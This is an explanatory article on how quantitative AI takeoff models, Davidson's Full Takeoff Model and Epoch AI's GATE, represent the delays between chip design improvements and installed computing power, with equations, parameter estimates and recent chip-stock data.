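# How quantitative models of AI takeoff represent hardware production lags

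## From a chip design to running compute, and what takeoff speed measures

A model of AI takeoff simulates how quickly artificial intelligence could go from being useful in part of the economy to matching people at all mental work. Most of the mathematics comes from the economics of growth. These models usually include a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the software part of the loop, AI systems help to write better training algorithms, and in the hardware part, they help to design better computer chips. The hardware part involves a delay because somebody has to make the new chips, install them and switch them on. The hardware production lag is the time from an improvement in chip design or chip-making to its effect on the computing power in use.

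Two of the main models come from overlapping groups of people. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presented the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The research group Epoch AI wrote the FTM's code, then built its own model, Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, which it described in *GATE* (2025).

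### From an idea to a data centre

Suppose researchers find a way to make an AI chip do more arithmetic for the same money, perhaps by arranging the arithmetic units better or improving how data moves between them. Engineers then write the idea as code that describes what every part of the circuit does in each clock cycle. Software tools turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors. The design team spends much of its time looking for errors, because nobody can change the transistors after manufacture.

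A fab, a factory that prints circuits onto discs of silicon, then makes a small test batch. Engineers power up these samples, look for faults and may have to order a corrected version. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* on the economics of AI chips, puts the time from first design code to working samples at about 18 months.

Volume production follows on the same kind of line, but the silicon that leaves the fab must still be packaged with memory before it is a usable AI chip. It needs data at a very high rate, so manufacturers mount it beside stacks of fast memory in a single package. The memory comes from other factories and the packaging lines have their own capacity limits, so a fab can raise its output without raising the number of finished chips.

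Finally, the chips go into servers and the servers into a data centre, which needs electric power, cooling and fast links between the machines. *GATE* uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark, with about 30,000 dollars buying roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second, or 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year per dollar. That figure applies to someone buying a few chips. A cluster of thousands costs more per operation because the buyer must also pay for cooling, power delivery, networking and staff.

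### Three kinds of hardware gain

AI could raise the world's computing power in three ways, and they do not pass through the same stages.

A better design for existing production lines has the shortest path. It goes through design, test production, volume production, packaging and installation, but nobody has to build a factory or invent a machine tool. The lag depends a good deal on how much improvement is available this way, and *Defying Moore* offers some evidence. The article sorts the operations in an AI workload by whether their speed is limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth (the rate at which data arrives) or delay. Moving a chip from a 12-nanometre manufacturing process to a much newer 3-nanometre one would speed up the arithmetic-bound operations about 14.5 times. It would not speed up the memory-bound operations, which would come to take up most of the running time. A workload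 resembling a large language model would therefore run at most 2.9 times faster overall, compared with the eight times that the traditional reading of Moore's law would suggest.

By contrast, a specialised design on the old 12-nanometre process outperformed Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre processes. The comparison relies on modelling and simulation, and it covers training on a single machine, not on the large clusters that AI companies use. Still, the result makes it plausible that AI designers could achieve a fair share of the hardware gains open to them without a new fab.

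A new manufacturing process has the longest path to running compute. Researchers must first make it work in a laboratory. Toolmakers must supply the machines, and may have to expand their own factories to do so. The chipmaker must refit or build a fab, then tune the process until enough of the chips work. Designers must adapt their chips to the new process. Test production, volume production, packaging and installation begin only after these steps.

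Building more factories to make an existing chip requires construction, machines, trained staff and a period of tuning, but no new research or chip design. The extra chips are useful only if memory, packaging and data centres expand with them. Davidson expects that AI systems, before they can do every kind of mental work, will raise the throughput of existing fabs and speed up the construction of new ones.

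A better chip design or manufacturing process raises FLOP per dollar, the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) that a dollar of chips buys. Extra factories raise the number of chips without changing FLOP per dollar. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* makes this split explicit by using worldwide spending on computation as a stand-in for the number of chips, and FLOP per dollar as a stand-in for the power of each chip. This simplification leaves out that a rush of demand would probably push up chip prices.

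### Takeoff speed and timelines

Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. A cognitive task is any work that a human brain does or that a person could do remotely, so a plumber's job includes some, such as working out what is wrong with the pipes. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

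Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He rejected 5% because a few isolated successes, such as driverless vehicles, could reach it, and 50% because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. He roughly calculates that AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output at 20%.

The definition depends on hardware because "automating" a task requires both an AI system that can do it and enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. In the FTM's simulations, the second requirement seldom delays automation, and the compute available for training matters far more. The definition also concerns what AI could do, which Davidson calls capabilities takeoff. Impact takeoff, the speed at which the economy actually changes, also depends on regulation, caution and the difficulty of reorganising firms.

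Takeoff speed is measured as a duration, whereas an AI timeline is a forecast of a date, such as the year in which AI could first automate every cognitive task. Davidson ran the FTM 10,000 times with varying assumptions, and the median run reached full automation in 2043 after a takeoff of 2.9 years. (The web documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives 2045 and 3.6 years.) In Davidson's runs, a tenth of takeoffs were shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth were longer than 12.5 years.

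The date of full automation and the duration of takeoff can move in opposite directions. If AI that can do 20% of tasks needs much less computation to train than expected, while AI that can do everything needs the same amount, the gap in computation between the two milestones is larger and takeoff is slower. But full automation comes sooner, because the weaker AI arrives and starts helping with research earlier. A change to the hardware lag could likewise affect the date and the duration by different amounts.

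### Effective compute

Both models measure progress towards these milestones in effective compute, which is physical computing power adjusted for the quality of the software running on it. For the largest training run in the world, Davidson writes it as a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software efficiency is how much each operation achieves compared with a base year. If better algorithms let one operation do what ten did in 2020, software efficiency is ten. *GATE* draws on research that found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months.

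The three factors multiply, so their continuously compounded growth rates add. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year while FLOP per dollar and software efficiency each grow at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, and a millionfold increase takes about 12.6 years. If FLOP per dollar did not grow, effective compute would grow at 70% a year and the same increase would take nearly 20 years.

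Takeoff time is then roughly a distance divided by a speed. Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, though he considers anything from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible. This means that AI that can do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute as AI that can do 20% of them. With his best-guess settings in the FTM, covering this distance takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about 5 years if AI also contributes to research and economic growth. The feedback loop therefore shortens takeoff by about seven years in that scenario, though some of the reduction comes from software progress.

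Part of the spending factor needs no new chips, because a developer can enlarge its training run by taking a bigger share of existing ones. Davidson guessed that by 2030 there would be room for a further ten- to hundredfold increase this way. If the distance to full automation is short, reallocation could cover most of it before the hardware lag had much effect.

Effective compute is a crude measure. *GATE* acknowledges that it reduces all algorithmic progress to one number, although some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, and that it leaves out the supply and quality of data.

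### How research turns into efficiency

Research drives two of the three factors, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency. Both models describe it with the same law, which economists first used for the productivity of whole economies:

$$\frac{\dot{E}}{E} = \theta \, E^{-\phi} \, R^{\lambda}$$

*E* is the efficiency of either hardware or software. The dot marks its rate of change, so the left side is the proportional growth rate. *R* is the research input per year, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ determines how quickly the easy gains run out. When φ is positive, the same research effort yields slower growth as efficiency rises. A negative φ would mean that earlier discoveries make later ones easier. The exponent λ accounts for crowding. If λ is below one, doubling the research done in a year less than doubles that year's progress, because people duplicate each other's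 work or wait for each other's results.

In GATE, *R* is money spent on research. The FTM calculates it from human labour, equipment and the work of AI systems, so automation of chip design appears as a larger *R*.

When φ is positive and constant, the equation has a simple solution. Efficiency grows in proportion to the total research ever done, adjusted for crowding, raised to the power 1/φ. The *Takeoff speeds report* states the same result in words: each time cumulative research input doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. This number *r* is the returns to R&D, and here it equals 1/φ. (Davidson's own φ is one minus the φ used above, so he writes *r* as 1/(1 − φ).)

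He estimated *r* for hardware by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending on semiconductor research. Between 2006 and 2022, the FLOP per dollar of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, grew 28% a year and cumulative research spending grew 5.4%, which gives an *r* of 5.2. Estimates for other periods range from 4.3 (2008 to 2018) to 7.1 (1970 to 2008), which suggests that returns have been falling. For software he settled on 1.25, from much weaker data. With these values, each doubling of hardware efficiency takes about 14% more research than the one before, and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 74% more. Efficiency can't keep doubling forever, so both models slow progress further as it nears an assumed maximum.

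The law contains its own delay, which is easy to confuse with the production lag. Efficiency depends on all the research done so far, and one year's extra effort adds little to a total built up over decades. Davidson calculates that if growth in annual spending on hardware research switched from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. A sudden jump in research input, which a large supply of AI chip designers might provide, would shorten this delay but would not speed up production at the fabs.

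### Why hardware gains arrive late

Gains in FLOP per dollar take effect more slowly than equal gains in software efficiency, even though the returns estimates make hardware look like the stronger half of the feedback loop. An algorithm that needs half as many operations makes every installed chip twice as useful as soon as its operator adopts the new software, although adopting a new training method may require a training run of several months. Doubling FLOP per dollar leaves installed chips unchanged. In *GATE*'s equations, software improvements therefore multiply the whole existing stock of compute, while hardware improvements affect only additions to it.

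The three-factor product leaves out this difference. It multiplies spending by the current FLOP per dollar, which gives the computing power a buyer could get if the newest design were already on sale and all the money went on new chips. Most of the computing power actually running comes from older designs, and the faster AI improves chip design, the further these fall behind the newest one.

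## A fixed waiting time: the hardware adoption delay in Davidson's model

Davidson represents part of the hardware production lag with a single number, the hardware adoption delay, which is the time between a chip's design and its commercial release. The delay applies only to gains in FLOP per dollar. Software gains in the Full Takeoff Model take effect immediately, and growth in the number of chips depends on a separate assumption about how fast the world can expand production. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website, the playground, where anyone can change the delay and rerun the model.

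### How AI research reaches the chips on sale

At each time step in the FTM, the effective compute in the largest training run so far determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson assumes that research tasks need slightly less training compute than tasks in the wider economy, so by the time AI can readily automate 20% of the wider economy's tasks, it might already have automated 40% of chip and software research tasks.

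Automation then raises the research input, *R*. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified formula for hardware research:

$$R = K^{\alpha}\, L^{(1-\alpha)(1-f)}\, C^{(1-\alpha)f}$$

*K* is the equipment used in research, *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. Some research needs physical tests of materials and trial chips, which neither people nor AI can replace with thought. The share of the work that equipment does is α, which Davidson sets at 0.3. As *f*, the share of cognitive research tasks that AI has automated, rises from zero to one, the weight in the formula moves from human researchers to compute.

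When AI has automated half of the cognitive tasks, the exponent on *C* is 0.35, so a tenfold increase in effective compute raises research input about 2.2 times. With full automation the exponent is 0.7, and the same increase raises research input fivefold. Compute matters so much because it grows far faster than the number of chip researchers. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, Davidson's ballpark figure, then once AI has automated about a quarter of the tasks, it adds more to the growth of hardware research than rising human spending does.

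The full model replaces this formula with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, a standard tool in growth economics that lets scarce inputs limit the contribution of the others. Equipment and the tasks that AI can't yet do both become bottlenecks. As a result, adding AI researchers can raise research input only up to a ceiling, whereas the simplified formula had no limit. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment would speed up hardware progress about a hundredfold.

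Both models use the same research law, in which more research input makes hardware efficiency grow faster. At first, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The FTM lowers this number by a constant amount for every tenfold improvement in FLOP per dollar, until it reaches zero at an assumed physical limit.

The delay enters at this point. Let *E*(*t*) be the FLOP per dollar that researchers have reached at time *t*, *H*(*t*) the FLOP per dollar of the chips on sale, and τ the hardware adoption delay. Then:

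$$H(t) = E(t - \tau)$$

With a delay of one year, the best chip that anyone can buy today is as good as the best design of a year ago. The model multiplies the year's spending on chips, *S*, by *H* to get the computing power that the new chips add to the world's stock, *Q*:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + S_t\, H_t$$

Developers use part of this stock for the largest training run, a larger run lets AI automate more tasks, and the loop begins again. (The old chips in *Q* slow the loop further, even when τ is zero.)

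Suppose FLOP per dollar is doubling every three years, roughly its recent pace, when automation suddenly raises annual research input to 2.2 times its previous level and holds it there. If researchers don't get in each other's way, their designs reach 1.6 times the starting FLOP per dollar after one year, compared with 1.25 times without the AI. But the chips on sale at the end of that year are only as good as the designs that existed at its start, so buyers first benefit from the AI researchers' work in the thirteenth month.

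The delay holds back more performance when research is faster. If FLOP per dollar grows steadily at a rate *g*, a delay of τ means that the newest designs offer *e*<sup>*g*τ</sup> times the FLOP per dollar of the chips on sale. When FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, a one-year delay makes this factor 1.26. At 88% a year, a rate that Davidson thinks hardware progress could eventually reach through human spending alone, the factor is 2.4.

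In the FTM's simulations, the median doubling time for FLOP per dollar falls from 3.1 years a decade before full automation to 0.3 years one year before it. If that last pace continued for a year, a one-year delay would hold back a tenfold improvement. So a constant delay that has little effect early in a takeoff can hold back much more progress near the end.

### The choice of one year

The playground's best-guess delay is 1 year. Its conservative setting, which makes takeoff slower, is 2.5 years, which corresponds to an estimate of the time needed to build a new fab. The aggressive setting is zero, on the grounds that some improvements are purely a matter of design, so existing production lines can print the new chips with practically no delay.

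The two outer settings correspond to the chip industry's division between design and fabrication. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes design as mainly intellectual work that requires skilled teams and good tools, and fabrication as mainly physical work in factories that can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. AI that exists only as software could speed up design much more directly than fabrication.

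In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls the parameter an "optional lag" between designing new chips and starting to manufacture them. At the least, he writes, an existing fab has to make the new chips. The industry may also have to build new manufacturing equipment, for example to make chips with smaller features. A footnote to the summary on Open Philanthropy's website gives a similar reason, that chipmakers sometimes need to upgrade their fabs or build new ones.

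Davidson explained the middle value in a public exchange with a reader. The reader first asked whether the model had another parameter for the time needed, after commercial release, to produce hundreds of thousands of chips and build a supercomputer from them. Davidson replied that it did not, and added that after the delay ends, it still takes months or years to produce enough copies of the new chip to make up a significant fraction of the world's computing power.

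The reader's second point was that large, quick gains in hardware efficiency might require not only a new fab but also new factories to build the machines inside it. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, might have to expand alongside TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading chips. Davidson agreed that this could make the delay significantly longer. He said the one-year figure was an average over improvements that do and don't need new fabs. He also agreed with the reader's third point, that additional delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

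Davidson did not give the weights behind his average, but his three settings imply a possible split. If design-only gains take no time and gains that need a new fab take 2.5 years, an average of one year means that 40% of hardware progress needs a new fab. The average is sensitive to both delays. With the same split, it would rise to 1.6 years if design-only gains took a year. If gains that need a new fab also took 4.5 years, the average would be 2.4 years, close to the setting that Davidson considers conservative.

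Even the conservative value, 2.5 years, is fairly short. It is below most of the 2 to 5 years that Davidson allows for building a fab when he estimates how fast chip production could grow. He based that range on a quick search, which found one source with a figure above 2 years, another with 3 to 5 years and a single fab that took 2.5. His simulations draw each parameter from between its aggressive and conservative values, so none of the 10,000 runs has a hardware adoption delay longer than 2.5 years.

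### Research spending after investors "wake up"

The delay determines when a hardware gain reaches buyers, but the size of the gain depends on research spending. Davidson expects spending to change sharply at "wake up", his term for the moment when governments, military leaders and large technology companies recognise that AI could produce tens of trillions of dollars a year. In the FTM, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, according to the main text of Davidson's summary, or 3%, according to a footnote.

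Before wake-up, the human and physical inputs to hardware research grow at about 4% a year. Afterwards they grow at about 17% a year, doubling roughly every four years. The *Takeoff speeds report* bases the faster rate on a few historical cases. American defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962. Between 2016 and 2021, research spending grew at 17% a year at ASML and 19% at Nvidia, but only 4 to 5% at TSMC. Space research grew at 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, but from a small base. Davidson would be surprised by a rate below 8% or above 35%.

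If cumulative research grew at 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow at 88% a year and double every nine months. But cumulative research takes many years to reach that growth rate. The hardware adoption delay comes after this slow response, so both postpone any gain from extra human spending.

The 17% does not include the work of AI researchers, and the two effects multiply. If human investment doubles the research input and automation doubles it again, the input quadruples.

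### The second lag, in the growth of chip production

A better chip design is of little use if the industry can't make many copies. Davidson assumes that after wake-up, the supply of chips limits spending much more than willingness to pay does. Someone who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips in 2022 couldn't have, because Nvidia's data-centre business had revenue of about $10 billion that year.

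His estimate for growth in worldwide spending on chips is 22% a year, or a doubling about every three years. He leaves price rises out of this figure, so it really describes the number of chips. The evidence in the *Takeoff speeds report* consists of four comparisons, which Davidson describes as weakly relevant:

| Comparison | Growth per year | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
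| Revenue of TSMC | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Number of fabs, judging by construction time | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He excluded the first comparison as the least informative because weak demand had limited the industry's growth. The midpoints of the other three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%, the figure used in the model.

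The fab comparison depends on a production lag, the time it takes to build a fab. Davidson imagines that the experts at each existing fab help to build one more while training new people to run it, so the number of fabs doubles in that time. A construction time of five years gives growth of 14% a year, and two years gives 35%. He thinks even this scenario is aggressive, so he chose a lower range.

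The 22% growth rate therefore includes the wait for new factories, though a user of the playground might not look for it there. Setting the hardware adoption delay to zero makes better designs available immediately but doesn't speed up the expansion of chip production. At a growth rate *n*, multiplying annual output by *k* takes ln(*k*)/*n* years. At 22%, annual chip output takes a little over three years to double and about ten and a half years to grow tenfold. Davidson would be surprised if the true rate were above 40%, and even at that rate a tenfold increase would take nearly six years.

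This second lag depends on how much extra output people want and shortens as AI improves, whereas the hardware adoption delay stays the same however good AI becomes. When AI automation makes the world economy grow faster, the FTM raises the growth of chip spending by the same number of percentage points. For example, an increase in economic growth from 3% to 5% would raise growth in chip spending from 22% to 24%.

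Davidson calls this treatment of chip production conservative. After wake-up, the model assigns a large share of AI systems to software and chip research but none specifically to building fabs or getting more chips out of existing ones. He argues that in reality people would probably direct AI towards chip manufacture, given the demand. In his simplified calculation, AI contributes more than human investment to the growth of chip spending only after it has automated about 45% of cognitive tasks. The threshold for chip research is 25%.

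The 22% limit applies to all chips combined, so AI chip production can grow faster for a while by taking capacity from other products. Davidson thought this explained much of the AI chip market's 30% annual growth at the time of his report. The FTM doesn't separate AI chips from other chips, which he considers a weakness. He expected factories to switch to AI chips more easily from other graphics processors than from the general-purpose processors in phones and laptops.

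### A new layout on an existing line

The model applies a single delay to very different kinds of progress. At one end, an AI system finds a better layout for a chip's circuits, which TSMC can print on its existing production lines.

In the FTM, the improvement counts as research output immediately and reaches buyers one year later. Under the aggressive setting, it would go on sale the same day. That can't be right for a change to the chip itself, because the new chip still has to go through test production and packaging. Part of the 18 months from first design code to working samples falls before the design is finished, and that part arguably belongs to the research stage in the FTM. But when working samples are ready, the chip is still not available in quantity. One year looks like a reasonable guess for this case, perhaps a little short.

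A constant delay becomes less suitable as AI gets better at design. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, an introduction to chip-design software, estimates that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by only about 20%. On those figures, the effort that goes into a leading chip rises by a quarter every year. AI could take over much of the extra work, which is largely writing code and looking for mistakes. If it did so quickly, it would shorten the time from idea to finished layout but not the wait for the fab to produce samples.

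A model would need separate stages to capture this. Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff at Princeton University modelled how a chip is made from tapeout, when designers send the finished layout to the fab, through to packaging. The chip shortage that began in 2020 prompted their work, and they wanted computer architects to treat the state of the supply chain as a constraint when choosing a design. In a takeoff model with the same structure, AI would shorten the stages that consist of thinking but not the physical ones.

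The FTM probably makes a second error with new layouts, in the opposite direction from the error caused by the delay. It counts all semiconductor research as one total, about $80 billion in 2022. Research on AI chips specifically was perhaps a few billion dollars, so it has much more room to grow quickly. Davidson thinks this smaller total is more relevant over short periods, while designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. Over long periods, he thinks the larger total is more relevant because progress depends on entirely new kinds of computing. The FTM may therefore underestimate hardware progress at first and overestimate it later.

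### A new manufacturing process

If AI systems work out how to print smaller transistors, the one-year delay is much too short. The FTM's estimate for building a fab is 2.5 years. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that a leading fab takes 2 to 4 years to build and costs $10 billion to $25 billion, most of it for hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses 4 to 5 years for a fab built from scratch. A chipmaker can sometimes upgrade an existing fab instead, which would shorten the wait.

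Getting the machines for a new chip factory could take longer than constructing the building. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the smallest features, and each costs about $300 million. If the new process needs a different machine, ASML and its suppliers must first develop and build it. The FTM has no separate quantity for this wait, so a user could only represent it by raising the model's single hardware adoption delay, which would also hold back every improvement in chip layout.

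In the model, research produces better chips and spending produces more of them, but a new fab with smaller transistors does both at once. Davidson concedes that the model's sharp division between hardware research and manufacturing isn't entirely realistic, and gives the construction of a fab for a new type of chip as an example of the two merging. He notes that if the new chip is completely different, it may be unclear whether the fab's extra computing power comes from the number of chips or from their quality.

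The equation for the stock also implies that every fab switches to new chips at the same time. It multiplies all of a year's spending by the FLOP per dollar of the chips on sale, so once the delay ends, every dollar spent on chips buys the new level of performance. In reality, a new process starts in one or two fabs while the others keep making older chips. Davidson is right that new chips take months or years to become a large part of the total, but in the model this happens only because older chips are already installed, not because production starts slowly.

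### When the average works

Despite these problems, one constant can replace two as long as hardware improves at a steady rate. The FTM's settings imply a 60–40 split between gains from new layouts and gains from new processes. If new layouts involve no wait and new processes take 2.5 years, the chips on sale during steady growth have exactly the same FLOP per dollar as they would if every gain took one year.

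The equivalence fails when progress suddenly accelerates, which is the situation takeoff models are built to study. Suppose hardware research has stalled and then starts to improve FLOP per dollar by 88% a year. After one year, the chips on sale would be 1.7 times better with two separate delays, because of the new layouts, and no better with the single delay. The two versions match again after 2.5 years, when chips are about 3.7 times better in both. On these assumptions, the single delay makes the start of a takeoff look slower than it should.

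With longer and more plausible waits, the error reverses and the FTM overstates the improvement. If the wait is one year for a new layout and four years for a new process, chips on sale would be 4.9 times better after four years of the same research, compared with 14 times better under the FTM's one-year setting. Nearly all of the 4.9-fold improvement comes from layouts, because the first chips made with the new processes are only just arriving by then.

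Four years is longer than the FTM's median takeoff. Davidson expects that by the time AI can do every cognitive task, earlier AI systems will have been automating a significant fraction of hardware research for years. But he also thinks the lags could be long enough that those systems will not yet have had much effect on the hardware in use.

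## Installed chips: why better designs raise total compute gradually

Even with no hardware adoption delay, a better chip would raise the world's computing power only gradually, as purchases of it added to the older chips already in use. A model that tracks both the compute stock (the total power of all installed chips) and the flow of new chips each year produces this lag without a separate parameter.

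### The stock equation

In *GATE*, the compute stock follows this law:

$$\dot{Q} = I\,H - \delta\,Q$$

*Q* is the stock, in operations per year. *I* is annual investment in new chips (excluding the extra cost of expanding quickly), *H* is the current FLOP per dollar, and δ is the depreciation rate, at which old chips drop out of use. *GATE* sets δ at 30% a year. *H* multiplies only the new investment. Davidson's FTM likewise adds each year's chips to a running total.

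Effective compute, *C*, is the stock multiplied by software efficiency, written here as *A*. The rule for differentiating a product then gives *GATE*'s second law:

$$\dot{C} = \frac{\dot{A}}{A}\,C - \delta\,C + I\,H\,A$$

Growth in software efficiency, *A*, multiplies all of *C*, while hardware efficiency, *H*, appears only in the last term, which describes new chips.

The second law is an approximation, because *GATE* also limits usable compute by how much heat the Earth can get rid of. The limit is 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations a year, assuming the most efficient conventional chips possible and 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. It has no practical effect yet, because installed compute is far smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. At *GATE*'s figure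 for the H100's speed, that is roughly 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations a year, about 300 million times below the limit.

### A sudden doubling of FLOP per dollar

A simple case, calculated from the stock equation rather than taken from either model's simulations, shows how long the stock takes to respond. In this case, FLOP per dollar doubles overnight and spending on chips continues as it would have otherwise. The doubling is about one generation's progress. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 have about 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

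Let *g* be the rate at which the stock was growing before the change. Without the new chip, the stock would have kept growing at *g* while chips dropped out at a rate of 0.3. After *t* years, the chips bought before the change would therefore make up a share *e*<sup>−(*g* + 0.3)*t*</sup> of this old path. Purchases made after the change would make up the rest. With the new chip on sale, those later purchases deliver twice as much, so the stock relative to its old path is:

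$$\frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{old}}} = 2 - e^{-(g+0.3)t}$$

The ratio starts at 1 and approaches 2, with half of the gain arriving after ln 2/(*g* + 0.3) years. If the stock was constant before the change, new chips were only replacing worn-out ones, and half of the gain takes 2.3 years to arrive and 90% takes 7.7 years. If the stock was doubling every year, *g* is 0.69 and these times fall to about 0.7 and 2.3 years.

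The lag shrinks when chip production grows fast. Old chips last equally long whether production grows fast or slowly, but in a fast-growing stock they soon become a small part of the total. If chips never wore out, total compute would reach half the gain from a better design in the time the stock takes to double.

AI that designs chips would produce a stream of improvements rather than one jump, and in that case the stock of chips behaves differently from a fixed delay. Suppose FLOP per dollar grows steadily at a rate *h* and spending on chips at a rate *s*. The newest chips then have 1 + *h*/(*s* + 0.3) times the average FLOP per dollar of the chips in use. If spending grows 70% a year, about the pace at which the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure, and FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, this factor is 1.28, almost the same as the 1.26 from a one-year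 adoption delay.

At the pace the FTM reaches just before full automation, a doubling every 0.3 years, old chips hold total compute back by a factor of 3.8 if that pace lasts long enough for the stock to adjust. A one-year delay would hold it back by a factor of ten. Late in a takeoff, old chips limit compute less than a fixed delay that matters about as much today, because once new chips are far better, the old ones soon contribute little to the total.

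### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI's most recent estimate, from Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), is that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the stock grows at the same rate, *g* is 0.92, and half the gain from a sudden doubling of FLOP per dollar arrives after 0.57 years (about seven months) and 90 per cent in just under two years.

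In January 2026, Epoch AI had estimated faster growth, at 3.3 times a year since 2022. The newer estimate leaves out 2023, when growth reached roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

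When the flow grows at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, but the two can differ for a while. In 2025 the stock tripled while the computing power of newly installed chips grew 2.7 times. At that pace the lag would be about six months. These figures measure computing power in H100 equivalents, based on peak 8-bit arithmetic speed, and would differ under another measure. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Jason Li compared this measure with an index of how well chips run AI agents, which also counts memory and communication between chips. Capacity grew 4.6 times on the index, against 2.6 times for arithmetic alone. For that kind of work, new chips probably displace old ones faster than the arithmetic figures indicate.

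A lag of six or seven months depends on continued growth in spending, which may not happen. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If spending stopped growing and FLOP per dollar kept improving by 30% a year, growth in total compute would eventually slow to 30% a year and the lag would rise to about 15 months. The FTM's assumptions also imply slower turnover than recent AI chip sales do, because its stock includes all chips. With 22% annual growth in chip production and a three-year doubling time for FLOP per dollar, half the gain from a better design would take about 11 months to reach the stock at *GATE*'s depreciation rate.

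### How quickly past generations took over

Past transitions took longer than the equation implies. Epoch AI's estimates of the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips cover two complete transitions. Ampere, the A100's generation, went from 4% of the total in the second quarter of 2020 to 49% a year later, and Hopper, the H100's generation, from 3% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49% a year later. Nvidia's total grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year over the whole period. At that rate, a new chip with 1.5 to 2 times the FLOP per dollar would have supplied half the total in about five months if all spending had switched to it at launch.

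Much of the difference comes from the gradual switch in sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s and more than 200,000 A100s in the third quarter of 2022. The two chips sold in similar numbers in early 2023. By the end of that year, the H100 had almost completely replaced the A100, with about 422,000 sold against 15,000. Both takeoff models omit this transition, and adding a few months for it would make them more realistic.

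The lag also varies between buyers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, which would cut its lag to five months. By the end of 2025, most of that computing power came from Blackwell, Hopper's successor, which had been on sale in volume for only about a year. A developer that fills a new data centre with the latest chips gets their full benefit for any training run inside it. The models instead draw training compute from the general stock, so they probably overstate this lag for the largest training run. The lag applies more directly to the number of AI systems that the world can run at once.

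### What the 30% stands for

*GATE*'s depreciation rate comes from Ostrouchov and colleagues' study of failures in Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia graphics processors. According to Epoch AI's summary, over six years each processor ran for 2.9 years on average between failures, which corresponds to roughly a third failing each year.

Newer chips seem to fail less often. During 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, engineers recorded 268 processor-related failures, which is about one per chip every nine years, or 11% a year. Such failure rates overstate how quickly chips wear out, because many chips that fail return to work. A rate of 30% is probably too high for wear alone.

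*GATE* justifies the rate partly by obsolescence, on the grounds that rapid progress makes older equipment uncompetitive within a few years. This makes sense for a chip's market value but fits less well in an equation that counts operations, because an H100 runs no slower after a better chip appears. *H* already includes the better chip's advantage, so subtracting the old chip for being inferior counts the same progress twice, unless its owner switches it off.

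The choice of depreciation rate matters much less when the stock of chips is growing quickly than when it is not growing. The table shows how many months it takes to get half the gain from a doubling of FLOP per dollar at three depreciation rates.

| Growth of the stock | No depreciation | 11% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 76 | 28 |
| 30% a year | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| Doubling every year | 12 | 10 | 8 |
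| 2.5 times a year | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 times a year | 8 | 7 | 6 |

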